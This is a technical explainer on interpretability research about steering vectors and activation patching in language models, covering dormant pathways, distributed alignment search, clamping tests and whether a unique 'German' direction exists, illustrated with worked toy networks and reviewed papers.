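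A suffix-derived direction is a better starting point than a function vector because it is the difference between two ordinary runs. Adding it back to its own prompt at a single layer with α = 1 restores the states that the suffix produced, so steering at this scale is equivalent to patching in those states at that layer.

This intervention could still fail for the same reason the one-layer patches failed in Qwen and Llama. If the template tokens have not yet collected the instruction by that layer, later layers would have to get it from the suffix, which is no longer there. The test therefore has to cover every layer. Patching the template tokens at all later layers would again provide a reference. The first word of the answer would then almost certainly match the run with the suffix, so whether the rest of the answer stays in German is more informative.

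The vectors that Akar recovered from suffixes often produced German even at α = 1, which looks much better than the natural-scale results for function vectors. But they acted at four layers at once, so a one-layer experiment would be a fairer comparison.

Averaging also complicates the natural scale. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that differences pointing in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than the typical difference. In the earlier two-number example, the changes (8, 2) and (−2, 6) have lengths of about 8.2 and 6.3, but their average, (3, 4), has a length of 5. Matching the typical length of the changes would require α of about 1.5. But the changes move the state only 6.4 and 3.6 units along the average direction, for a mean of 5, which corresponds to α = 1. At α = 1.5, the vector moves the state 7.5 units in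 that direction, further than either prompt did. A report of natural-scale steering should therefore give both the length of the natural changes and how far they move the state along the steering direction.

The move-swap test can also be adapted to German. If the direction sets a value that means "the answer is in German", its effect should depend on the question. After "What is seven written as a word?" the steered model should answer "sieben", and after "What colour is grass?" it should answer "grün". A direction that only made common German words more likely would often fail to produce the right answers. Passing this test would still be weaker evidence than passing the one in the puzzle, because a German answer can take many forms, while the puzzle's rules allow only one next state.

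In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to extend this idea to values without a known rule. They recorded a hidden state before choosing what to ask the model next, then compared the model's responses to many possible requests, such as comparing, checking or reversing a relation. Two states that lead to the same answer now can lead to different responses to these later requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, one compact code for all the requests described the responses more concisely than a separate code for each. Blocking the paths that seemed to carry the shared code removed 75% of its effect, compared with 15% when they blocked similar paths. However, the method wrongly found a shared code in one of 12 small models built without one.

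For a German direction, the later requests could include answering a question, continuing a story or naming the language of the reply. The states produced by the suffix and by steering should lead to similar behavior on each of these requests, not just on the questions used to derive the direction.

An experimenter could adapt the conflicting-continuation test by deriving the direction only from questions whose German answers begin with "Die", then using it on questions whose answers should begin with "Nein". If the steered model still begins its answers with "Die", the direction raises the probability of that opening.

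## Can an intervention succeed by a route the model never uses?

A patch can produce exactly the right output through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such a part a dormant pathway and illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand.

### A three-number example

The network takes a number $x$, forms the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

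$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so its output always equals its input. The third coordinate carries the number through. The first also holds the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter wants the network to treat an input of 1 as if it were 5. Patching the third coordinate changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 as (0.71, 0.71, 0), also produces 5. The states for inputs 5 and 1, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), have projections of 3.54 and 0.71 onto this direction, so the patch moves the state by the difference, 2.83, which adds (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

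The second patch works just as well, although it doesn't change the coordinate that normally carries the number. The first coordinate supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. Patching only the first gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1, and patching only the second changes nothing because that coordinate is zero for both inputs.

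Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no value along it changes the output. They call it dormant if values from ordinary inputs make almost no difference to the output but some other value would. A direction that combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one can look like the variable the model uses.

### Searching for a direction that works

Few experimenters would pick (1, 1, 0) by hand, but an automatic search might find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction along which patching has a chosen effect. The experimenter first names a variable, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and collects pairs of prompts. For each pair, the experimenter works out the answer $c_i$ that the model should give if only that variable changed. Starting from a random direction $u$, the search repeatedly adjusts it to make these answers more likely,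 while the model's weights stay fixed:

$$\max_{u}\;\sum_i \log p\left(c_i \,\middle|\, h_i + (h_i^*\cdot u - h_i\cdot u)\,u\right)$$

The expression after the bar is the patch along a single direction, with $h_i^*$ taken from the other prompt in the pair. DAS can also search for several directions at once. The usual score for DAS is the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the intended answer.

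The score depends only on the output, so any route to the right answer counts. In the three-number network, patching from $x$ to $x'$ along a direction $(a, b, c)$ of length 1 changes the output by

$$(x'-x)(a+c)(2b+c)$$

The factor $a+c$ measures how much the inputs differ along the direction, and $2b+c$ measures how much moving along it changes the output. Infinitely many directions make the product of these factors 1, and all of them give the right output. If the search instead maximizes the push towards the new answer, the best direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). This takes the output from 1 to 9.3, partly through the dormant second coordinate.

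### The first cases in language models

An MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the hidden state. At least 2,304 independent directions inside the MLP therefore have no effect on what the MLP adds, but values along them can still vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in a task where GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The model normally answers "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays little part in this. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this variable inside that MLP and another in the hidden state after the same layer:

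| What they patched | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 numbers in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

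The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a drop of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did not change the answer. The hidden-state direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which in this case was the part that three attention heads known to select the name can't read.

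The researchers found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They even found an effective direction in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction evidently doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

### Can a sound explanation fail the same test?

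Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a direction the model uses can also have a large disconnected part. In the three-number network, a direction is disconnected if it is at right angles to the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The direction of the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the coordinate that carries the number.

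The figure of 1.8 comes from using the remainder at its own length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of exactly 5, so the third coordinate passes the test. But (1, 1, 0) also passes, because removing everything at right angles to (0, 2, 1) leaves the same direction as it does for the third coordinate.

The test distinguishes the two only if the experimenter treats only the first coordinate as disconnected. Removing that coordinate from (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0), which has no effect when patched. The result therefore depends on how the experimenter divides up the hidden state, which supports the broader objection even though the example fails. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in rotated coordinates the misleading direction would take the place of the ordinary one. They argue that real models are different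 because the boundaries between components, such as an MLP and an attention head, are not arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The Eiffel Tower experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In the name task, they regard reversing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as cutting the preference by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that halving the preference is a large effect for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer. Even so, few researchers would take 4.2% as evidence that they had found the model's variable, so the name task is a weak example of how DAS could mislead someone in practice.

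The disagreement is partly about what counts as an illusion. The MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out. If so, the patch would reveal something real by changing only one of them. Wu and colleagues see such findings as facts about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports them.

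Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, was also an author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. They recommend searching in the hidden state rather than inside an MLP, because all of the model's computation at a token position passes through the hidden state. Suffix-derived directions are in the hidden state, which is encouraging, but the misleading patch still works in the three-number network, where everything passes through the hidden state too.

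### Harmless and pernicious departures from natural states

Patching along (1, 1, 0) puts the network into the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. But the sound patch also produces such a state, (1, 0, 5). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, therefore distinguishes between harmless and pernicious departures from natural states.

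A departure $v$ is harmless to many claims if the later computation $\psi$ gives the same result with or without it, for every state $h$ under study:

$$\psi(h+v)=\psi(h)$$

An intervention can push activations away from their natural values without doing harm. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 50 makes no difference. A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or changes the model's behaviour in contexts that the experimenter didn't test. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. If a later layer cancels a change, the change is harmless to a claim about the output but could still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

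Grant and colleagues show that a difference of means can cause a pernicious departure. Their network has a hidden state of four numbers and three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
r_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
r_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network assigns a state to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is $v$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding $v$ to the class B states gives:

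| State | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus $v$: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus $v$: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works for both B states, but through different units. The steered second state activates the first unit, as one of the natural A states does. The steered first state activates only the third unit, which is inactive for all four natural states. Steering can therefore use a dormant pathway even at natural scale (α = 1). The mean of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a total of zero, so it isn't in class A even though both of the states it averages are.

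In an extension of this network, the active third unit also makes another class, C, more likely. Whether the network outputs C also depends on a number supplied by the context. This number must be at least 1 on natural states, but after steering it only has to be above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number was below 0.75 would see the intended answer every time.

To find out how common departures are in language models, Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states produced by three methods. They tested difference-of-means patching and sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a limited set of features) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS in another Llama-based model. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For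 all three methods, the produced states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

They also propose a training penalty that keeps DAS closer to natural states. For each patch, they average natural states that already have the intended values of the variables, and call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty increases with the patched state's distance from this average and decreases as the two point in more similar directions:

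$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

Here $\hat h$ is the patched state. In the Llama-based model, adding a small amount of this penalty to the DAS objective brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial network, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, and a small departure can still activate a dormant pathway.

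### Planting dormant pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen solved this problem by building dormant pathways into Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Their experiments used two tasks, verb agreement (such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet") and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

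Each planted unit measures the input to an MLP along some direction and subtracts a threshold. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the highest value their test sentences produced. If the highest value is 4 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit outputs zero on every test sentence. An intervention that raises the value to 6 makes the unit output 1.8, which pushes the model towards one of the two answers.

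Liu and Chen tested whether an intervention relied on the planted units by repeating it with those units switched off. If the intended answer disappeared, they counted the original result as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, differences of means at strengths up to 5, and DAS.

They then tested whether various measures could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes, and scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 5 and two genuine ones score 1 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below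 0.5 means that the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

Distance to the nearest natural state at the intervention site was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. Its AUROC on the pronoun task was 0.21 to 0.44 in the three larger models and 0.35 to 0.46 in GPT-2. On verb agreement, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62. Successes through the wrong mechanism were therefore often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

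The three-number network shows the same pattern. The misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest natural state, (2, 0, 2). The sound patch gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest one, (3, 0, 3).

### Testing what happens after the intervention

A better test looked at later layers. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values that each later MLP unit took on ordinary prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every unit to its range, so that a unit above its usual maximum, for example, was held at that maximum. If $D$ is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ the same difference after clamping, the score is

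$$\frac{\max(0,\; D - D_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical } D \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

For example, if clamping lowers the difference from 4 to 1 and the typical difference is 3, the score is 1. In the network with classes A and B, clamping the third unit to its natural value of zero would cancel the steering effect on the first B state and leave the effect on the second unchanged.

The clamping test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. These high scores partly result from the test's design, because clamping a planted unit that is normally silent nearly switches it off. Individual results also varied. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

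A harder version spread the pathway over 128 existing units and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Clamping then scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the units' values towards natural combinations before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen. But for pronouns, this method scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, close to chance. A low score on the clamping test therefore doesn't rule out a dormant pathway.

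### Searches find the planted routes

Liu and Chen also ran DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed units outside their natural ranges, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. For verb agreement, where the models' own signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. DAS had not used the test pairs in its search, so success on new examples does not guarantee that a direction follows the model's normal route.

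The researchers then prevented DAS from using either the direction it had found in the original model or the 32 directions along which hidden states vary most. It still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples in the pronoun task, and most of these successes relied on the planted pathways.

A penalty on unusual activity in later layers can steer DAS towards the ordinary route only if that route is available. The penalty worked well in GPT-2 when the pathways pushed units outside their ranges. It cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly 100% to below 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the main natural directions, the penalty made it succeed less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the pathways.

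### What happens in unmodified models?

Experiments with planted pathways show what a search can exploit, but not how often such pathways exist naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successes in which clamping removed more than the typical logit difference. For full patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia and zero in Qwen. For differences of means alone, it never exceeded 0.2%, which is reassuring for directions derived by averaging.

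The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen, in which the search had to avoid both the direction found by ordinary DAS and the single direction along which hidden states vary most. Of its successes, 49 of 154 on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns exceeded the threshold. All 59 came from interventions at the final token, where no successes from full patches or differences of means exceeded it. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under the same restriction, across three tasks, exceeded the threshold.

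The Qwen cases are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the correct mechanism and clamping can affect later layers in unexpected ways. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out such successes either. With planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed units outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. The test also covers only MLP units at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention, the only way a suffix can affect the template tokens.

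### Can an optimised suffix use a dormant pathway?

An optimised suffix is text, so every state it produces is reachable, and running a model with it is not an intervention. But the suffix is optimised for its effect, much as a direction is in DAS, and it can be very unlike anything a user would write.

Whether such a suffix can activate a dormant pathway depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Makelov and colleagues define a dormant pathway relative to a particular distribution of inputs, and the units Liu and Chen planted are inactive only on the test sentences. Suppose a unit that promotes German activates only when its input exceeds 4.2, and no written request for German raises that input above 4. If an unreadable suffix raises it to 6, the unmodified model produces German through that unit. This would show that the model can use the route, but not that it does so when someone asks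 for German in words.

These experiments don't show that optimised suffixes work by a route the model never uses, but there is reason to suspect it. Kervadec and colleagues found that machine-generated prompts activated rather different MLP units from human-written ones, even when both asked for the same fact. On the other hand, a suffix search is much more constrained than DAS, which can choose any direction at the place of intervention. A suffix has to be made of real tokens and act through all the earlier layers.

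The risk also depends on how the suffixes were chosen. Akar chose most of them to imitate the hidden states of a steered run rather than to produce German. If the original steering vector relied on a dormant pathway, the search would favour suffixes that activated the same one. That vector was a difference of means, so the low rates in unmodified models give some reassurance, though they come only from simple two-choice tasks. The suffixes that Akar optimised to produce a German opening are closer to DAS, because any route to those words would improve their score.

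Searching for a separate suffix for each prompt increases the risk of overfitting. A suffix that also works on new prompts is better evidence, but DAS found planted pathways that worked on new examples too.

Even if the suffix uses the model's ordinary route, a direction derived from the average change it makes might use a dormant pathway, as in the example with classes A and B. An experimenter could adapt the clamping test to check both the suffix and the direction for this problem. They would record the range of each later unit while the model responds in German to many different written requests, then clamp the units to these ranges in three further runs, one with a new written request, one with the optimised suffix and one with the derived direction.

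If the new request no longer produces German under clamping, the clamping is too disruptive. If the request and the suffix both still work but the direction fails, the unusual route probably came from averaging or from adding the vector without the suffix. If the suffix fails too, the unusual route probably existed before anyone derived a direction from the suffix. Attention outputs would need similar limits, and the test could still miss a pathway that combines ordinary values in an unusual way.

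A researcher could get a clearer answer by adding a unit that promotes German output but stays inactive on ordinary prompts, including written requests for German, and then running the suffix search. Switching the unit off would show how often the suffixes, and the directions derived from them, depended on it.

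## Is there a single direction to find?

Talking about "the German direction" assumes that there is only one. If many different vectors make a model answer in German, showing that one of them works is only weak evidence that the model represents German along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors normally do produce the same behavior. They call steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that no experiment on a model's outputs can single one out.

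### Different vectors with the same effect

The argument is about small changes. Near a given hidden state, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the added vector:

$$\text{logits}(h+\alpha v) \approx \text{logits}(h) + \alpha Jv$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the hidden state. Suppose some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$. Then $J(v+v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer alike. All such vectors form the null space of $J$. If it contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors steer like $v$.

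For example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the logit of a German word minus that of an English word is $2h_1 + h_2$. Adding (3, 4) to the hidden state raises this difference by 10. Adding (1, −2) doesn't change it, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. Adding multiples of (1, −2) to (3, 4) gives other directions, such as (4, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 10). Each of these also raises the difference by 10, even though (5, 0) and (0, 10) are at right angles.

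These vectors are different, but they all work for the same reason. Each one is (4, 2) plus some multiple of (1, −2), and removing that multiple wouldn't change its effect. A component with no effect can't explain why steering works, though it does make the part of the vector that matters harder to recognise.

Other prompts can also distinguish vectors that have the same effect on one prompt, because $J$ depends on the hidden state. If a second prompt has a logit difference of $h_1 + h_2$, the vectors (3, 4), (4, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 10) raise it by 7, 6, 5 and 10. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in every prompt's null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share a large null space, so more data wouldn't help. But they assume in their proof that a null space exists, and they don't show that prompts share one. A model has many more logits than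 numbers in a hidden state, so the null space could contain only zero.

At the last layer, lengthening the hidden state has exactly no effect on the logits, because the model rescales the state to a standard length before computing them. But this inert direction is the direction of the hidden state itself, so it is different for every prompt.

### How strong is the experimental evidence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts and used automatic classifiers to score the answers. They measured differences between scores in standard deviations and treated those below 0.2 as negligible.

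The main test added a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Over ten such vectors, the size of the change averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and stayed below 0.19 for every trait. With 100 test prompts per comparison, chance alone would give an average of about 0.11 if the scores were independent, so the added vectors had little detectable effect. In a larger test with 50 vectors per trait, the averages varied more, from 0.08 to 0.29, and exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

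These results depend on the length of $v$, which Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report. Adding a vector of length one at right angles to $v$ turns it by 45° if $v$ has length one, but by only 3° if $v$ has length 20, in which case almost any addition of that length would look harmless. Length one also isn't a comparable amount in different models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), hidden states in the older models GPT-J and Pythia were 5 to 20 times as long as those in Llama.

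A second experiment used random vectors orthogonal to $v$ and of the same length, and measured how far they moved the next-token logits. Adding such a vector on top of $v$ moved the logits 54 to 84% as far as $v$ itself had in Llama, and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen. Random orthogonal vectors are therefore far from the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this experiment differently, because the orthogonal vector moved the logits only 47 to 73% as far as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But the replacement removes $v$ as well as adding a new vector. If the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, this change is √2 times as long as adding one of them alone. The expected ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 71%, even if every direction affected the logits equally. The five ratios for Qwen were between 67% and 73%.

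Their estimate that the null space makes up 86 to 94% of the space is based on directions along which hidden states hardly varied over 200 prompts, not on measurements of $J$. They acknowledge that they haven't shown these directions to be the same as the null space. With 200 prompts, hidden states can vary along at most 199 independent directions around their mean, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would show no variation, whatever their effect on the model. A direction along which hidden states hardly vary on ordinary inputs can also have a large effect, as dormant pathways show.

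Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest a simpler reason why a random vector may leave the formality score unchanged. It may make some formal words more likely and others less likely, so that its effects on formality roughly cancel. In that case the two vectors produce different answers that are equally formal.

### Two extraction methods

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the hidden states for the same prompts varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

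The most striking case was sentiment in Llama, where the vectors had a similarity of −0.54 and their scores differed by 0.19. The angle between the vectors is about 123°, though Venkatesh and Kurapath describe them as nearly opposite. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same calculation could have returned the reverse vector, with a similarity of +0.54. If one version made answers more positive, the other should have made them more negative. Unless the researchers chose the sign for its effect, the similar scores may just mean that neither vector changed sentiment much. Scores without steering would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

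These objections don't change the general point that a behavioural score can't show which components of a successful vector cause the effect, especially when the score is a single number such as the share of German answers. The experiments don't establish that most directions have no effect, or that unrelated directions work equally well.

### Searching for an alternative

A more direct test is to exclude the first direction and search for another. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this with vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. At layers 14 and 15, they trained a second vector at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both. Accuracy was lower with each successive vector. This is evidence against there being many equally good directions, at least for that task.

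Even if the new vectors had worked as well, they could have done so for the same reason. In the two-number example, (8, −6) is at right angles to (3, 4) but also raises the logit difference by 10, because it too equals (4, 2) plus a multiple of (1, −2). In a larger space, 25 vectors can all be at right angles to one another while each has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the same effective direction. To have the same effect as a vector along that direction, each would need to be five times as long.

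Components outside the main direction may also have effects that don't show up in an average. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a space with fewer dimensions than concepts can't give every concept a direction at right angles to the rest. The change needed to bring out one concept therefore overlaps with others. Part of a steering vector can support the intended concept on one input and a competing concept on another, even when the vector's overall angle to the ideal direction is the same. The derivation uses an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one output, but the paper reports evidence for the pattern across 100 concepts and several models.

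Researchers should therefore compare vectors' results on individual prompts. Two vectors that each produce German on 20 of 30 prompts might succeed on the same 20, or they might share as few as 10 successes.

### Do different vectors act through the same components?

Vectors that look different where they are applied might still affect the output through the same later parts of the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, using whether a model declines a request as the test case.

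Cheng and colleagues let the steered model write a whole answer, then ran the model on that fixed text with and without steering. At each position where the steered model's next token differed from the token the unsteered model preferred, they measured the logit of the steered model's token minus the logit of the other. Activation patching usually compares two different prompts and looks at only one next token.

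They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this difference. A connection carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. If $u$ is the sender's output with steering and $u^*$ its output without, the estimated effect is

$$(u-u^*)^{\top}\,\bar g$$

Here $\bar g$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the receiver's input, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and the full strength. This method is much faster than separately patching each of the 124,441 connections that Llama has after the steering layer.

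The most important connections that link the steering layer to the output form a circuit. To check a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steered the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value. If $m$ is the logit difference, the share of the steering effect that remains is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{unsteered})}{m(\text{fully steered}) - m(\text{unsteered})}$$

For example, if the difference is −2 without steering, 8 with full steering and 6.5 with the circuit alone, the circuit preserves 8.5/10, or 85%. Reaching this level took about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The remaining connections on their own preserved almost none of the effect.

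The researchers repeated this in Gemma and Llama with three kinds of vector at the same layer. They computed one as a difference of means, trained another to make example answers more likely, and trained a third to favour one answer over its opposite. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but of any two circuits, the larger contained roughly 90% or more of the smaller. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random sets of connections twice as large preserved less than 10%.

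Two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still steer a model through the same component. Suppose they share a component of length 1, and each also has an unrelated component of length 2. Their cosine similarity is only 0.2, even if the shared component produces all of the steering effect. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the vectors' entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the steering effect. In Gemma and Llama, the remaining entries coincided across the three kinds of vector more often than expected by chance.

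However, the three kinds of vector weren't fully independent, because some of the answers used for training came from a model steered with the difference of means. Cheng and colleagues also didn't trace a vector for any other behaviour, so the shared circuit might be specific to declining requests, or it might be the route that any strong change at that layer takes. Tracing a vector for German at the same layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

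### Where attention looks and what it carries

An attention head compares the current token's query with every token's key to set its weights, then uses those weights to average the tokens' values. Cheng and colleagues used the difference of means to test which of these steps steering relies on. At each new token, they ran the model without steering, recorded one part of the computation, and put it into the steered run. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to the values in one and from the inputs to the MLPs in the other, but kept any indirect changes it had already caused.

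| What they held at its unsteered value or removed | Average loss of steering effect | Range over models and tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 9% | 3–15% |
| All attention values | 64% | 47–96% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47% | 17–86% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLP inputs | 45% | 23–76% |

The steered model therefore attended to nearly the same tokens as before but took different content from them. The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes interact, so they aren't shares of the total.

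The attention weights should matter little here, because adding the same vector to every key leaves them unchanged. *DISCO* (2025), which steers queries, keys and values separately, includes a proof of this. The addition shifts every token's score by the same amount, and the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%, and scores of 5 and 4 give the same weights. Adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to the head's output, because the weights sum to 1. For a whole model the result is only approximate, because changing the queries can still alter the weights and normalisation makes the addition slightly different at each token.

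Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every token position. Adding a suffix-derived direction only at the template positions would change only those tokens' keys. In the example, raising only the first score from 2 to 5 changes the weights to 98% and 2%. Attention weights could therefore matter much more for this kind of steering, and for the suffix itself, whose tokens take attention away from the rest of the text.

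Passing them through the value weights of individual heads also made some vectors easier to interpret. In Gemma, the vector trained on example answers favoured tokens with no clear connection to the behaviour, but after this step the top tokens included "never" and "prohibition". The researchers selected these words from longer lists, and one head gave sensible words only when they reversed the sign, so the method is better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. The same calculation could show whether directions from several German suffixes promote similar words through the same heads.

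### What happens in later layers

Sinii and colleagues traced the effects of steering vectors through the rest of the model. They trained one vector at a time, at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most layers of Qwen, the vector produced a large improvement, raising the average score on six mathematics tests from 14% to as much as 40%. Retraining all the weights raised it to 44%.

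The measurements don't support the idea that an early vector works by turning into the vector that training finds at a later layer. In Qwen, the change caused by steering at layer 14 had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. The direction of the change remained fairly consistent from token to token, so it hadn't become noise. Vectors from different layers can evidently produce similar gains without passing through one common direction.

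Their effects did converge near the output. At the end of Qwen, the average changes caused by vectors from every layer except the last had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because any two interventions that favour the same words must eventually change the same logits.

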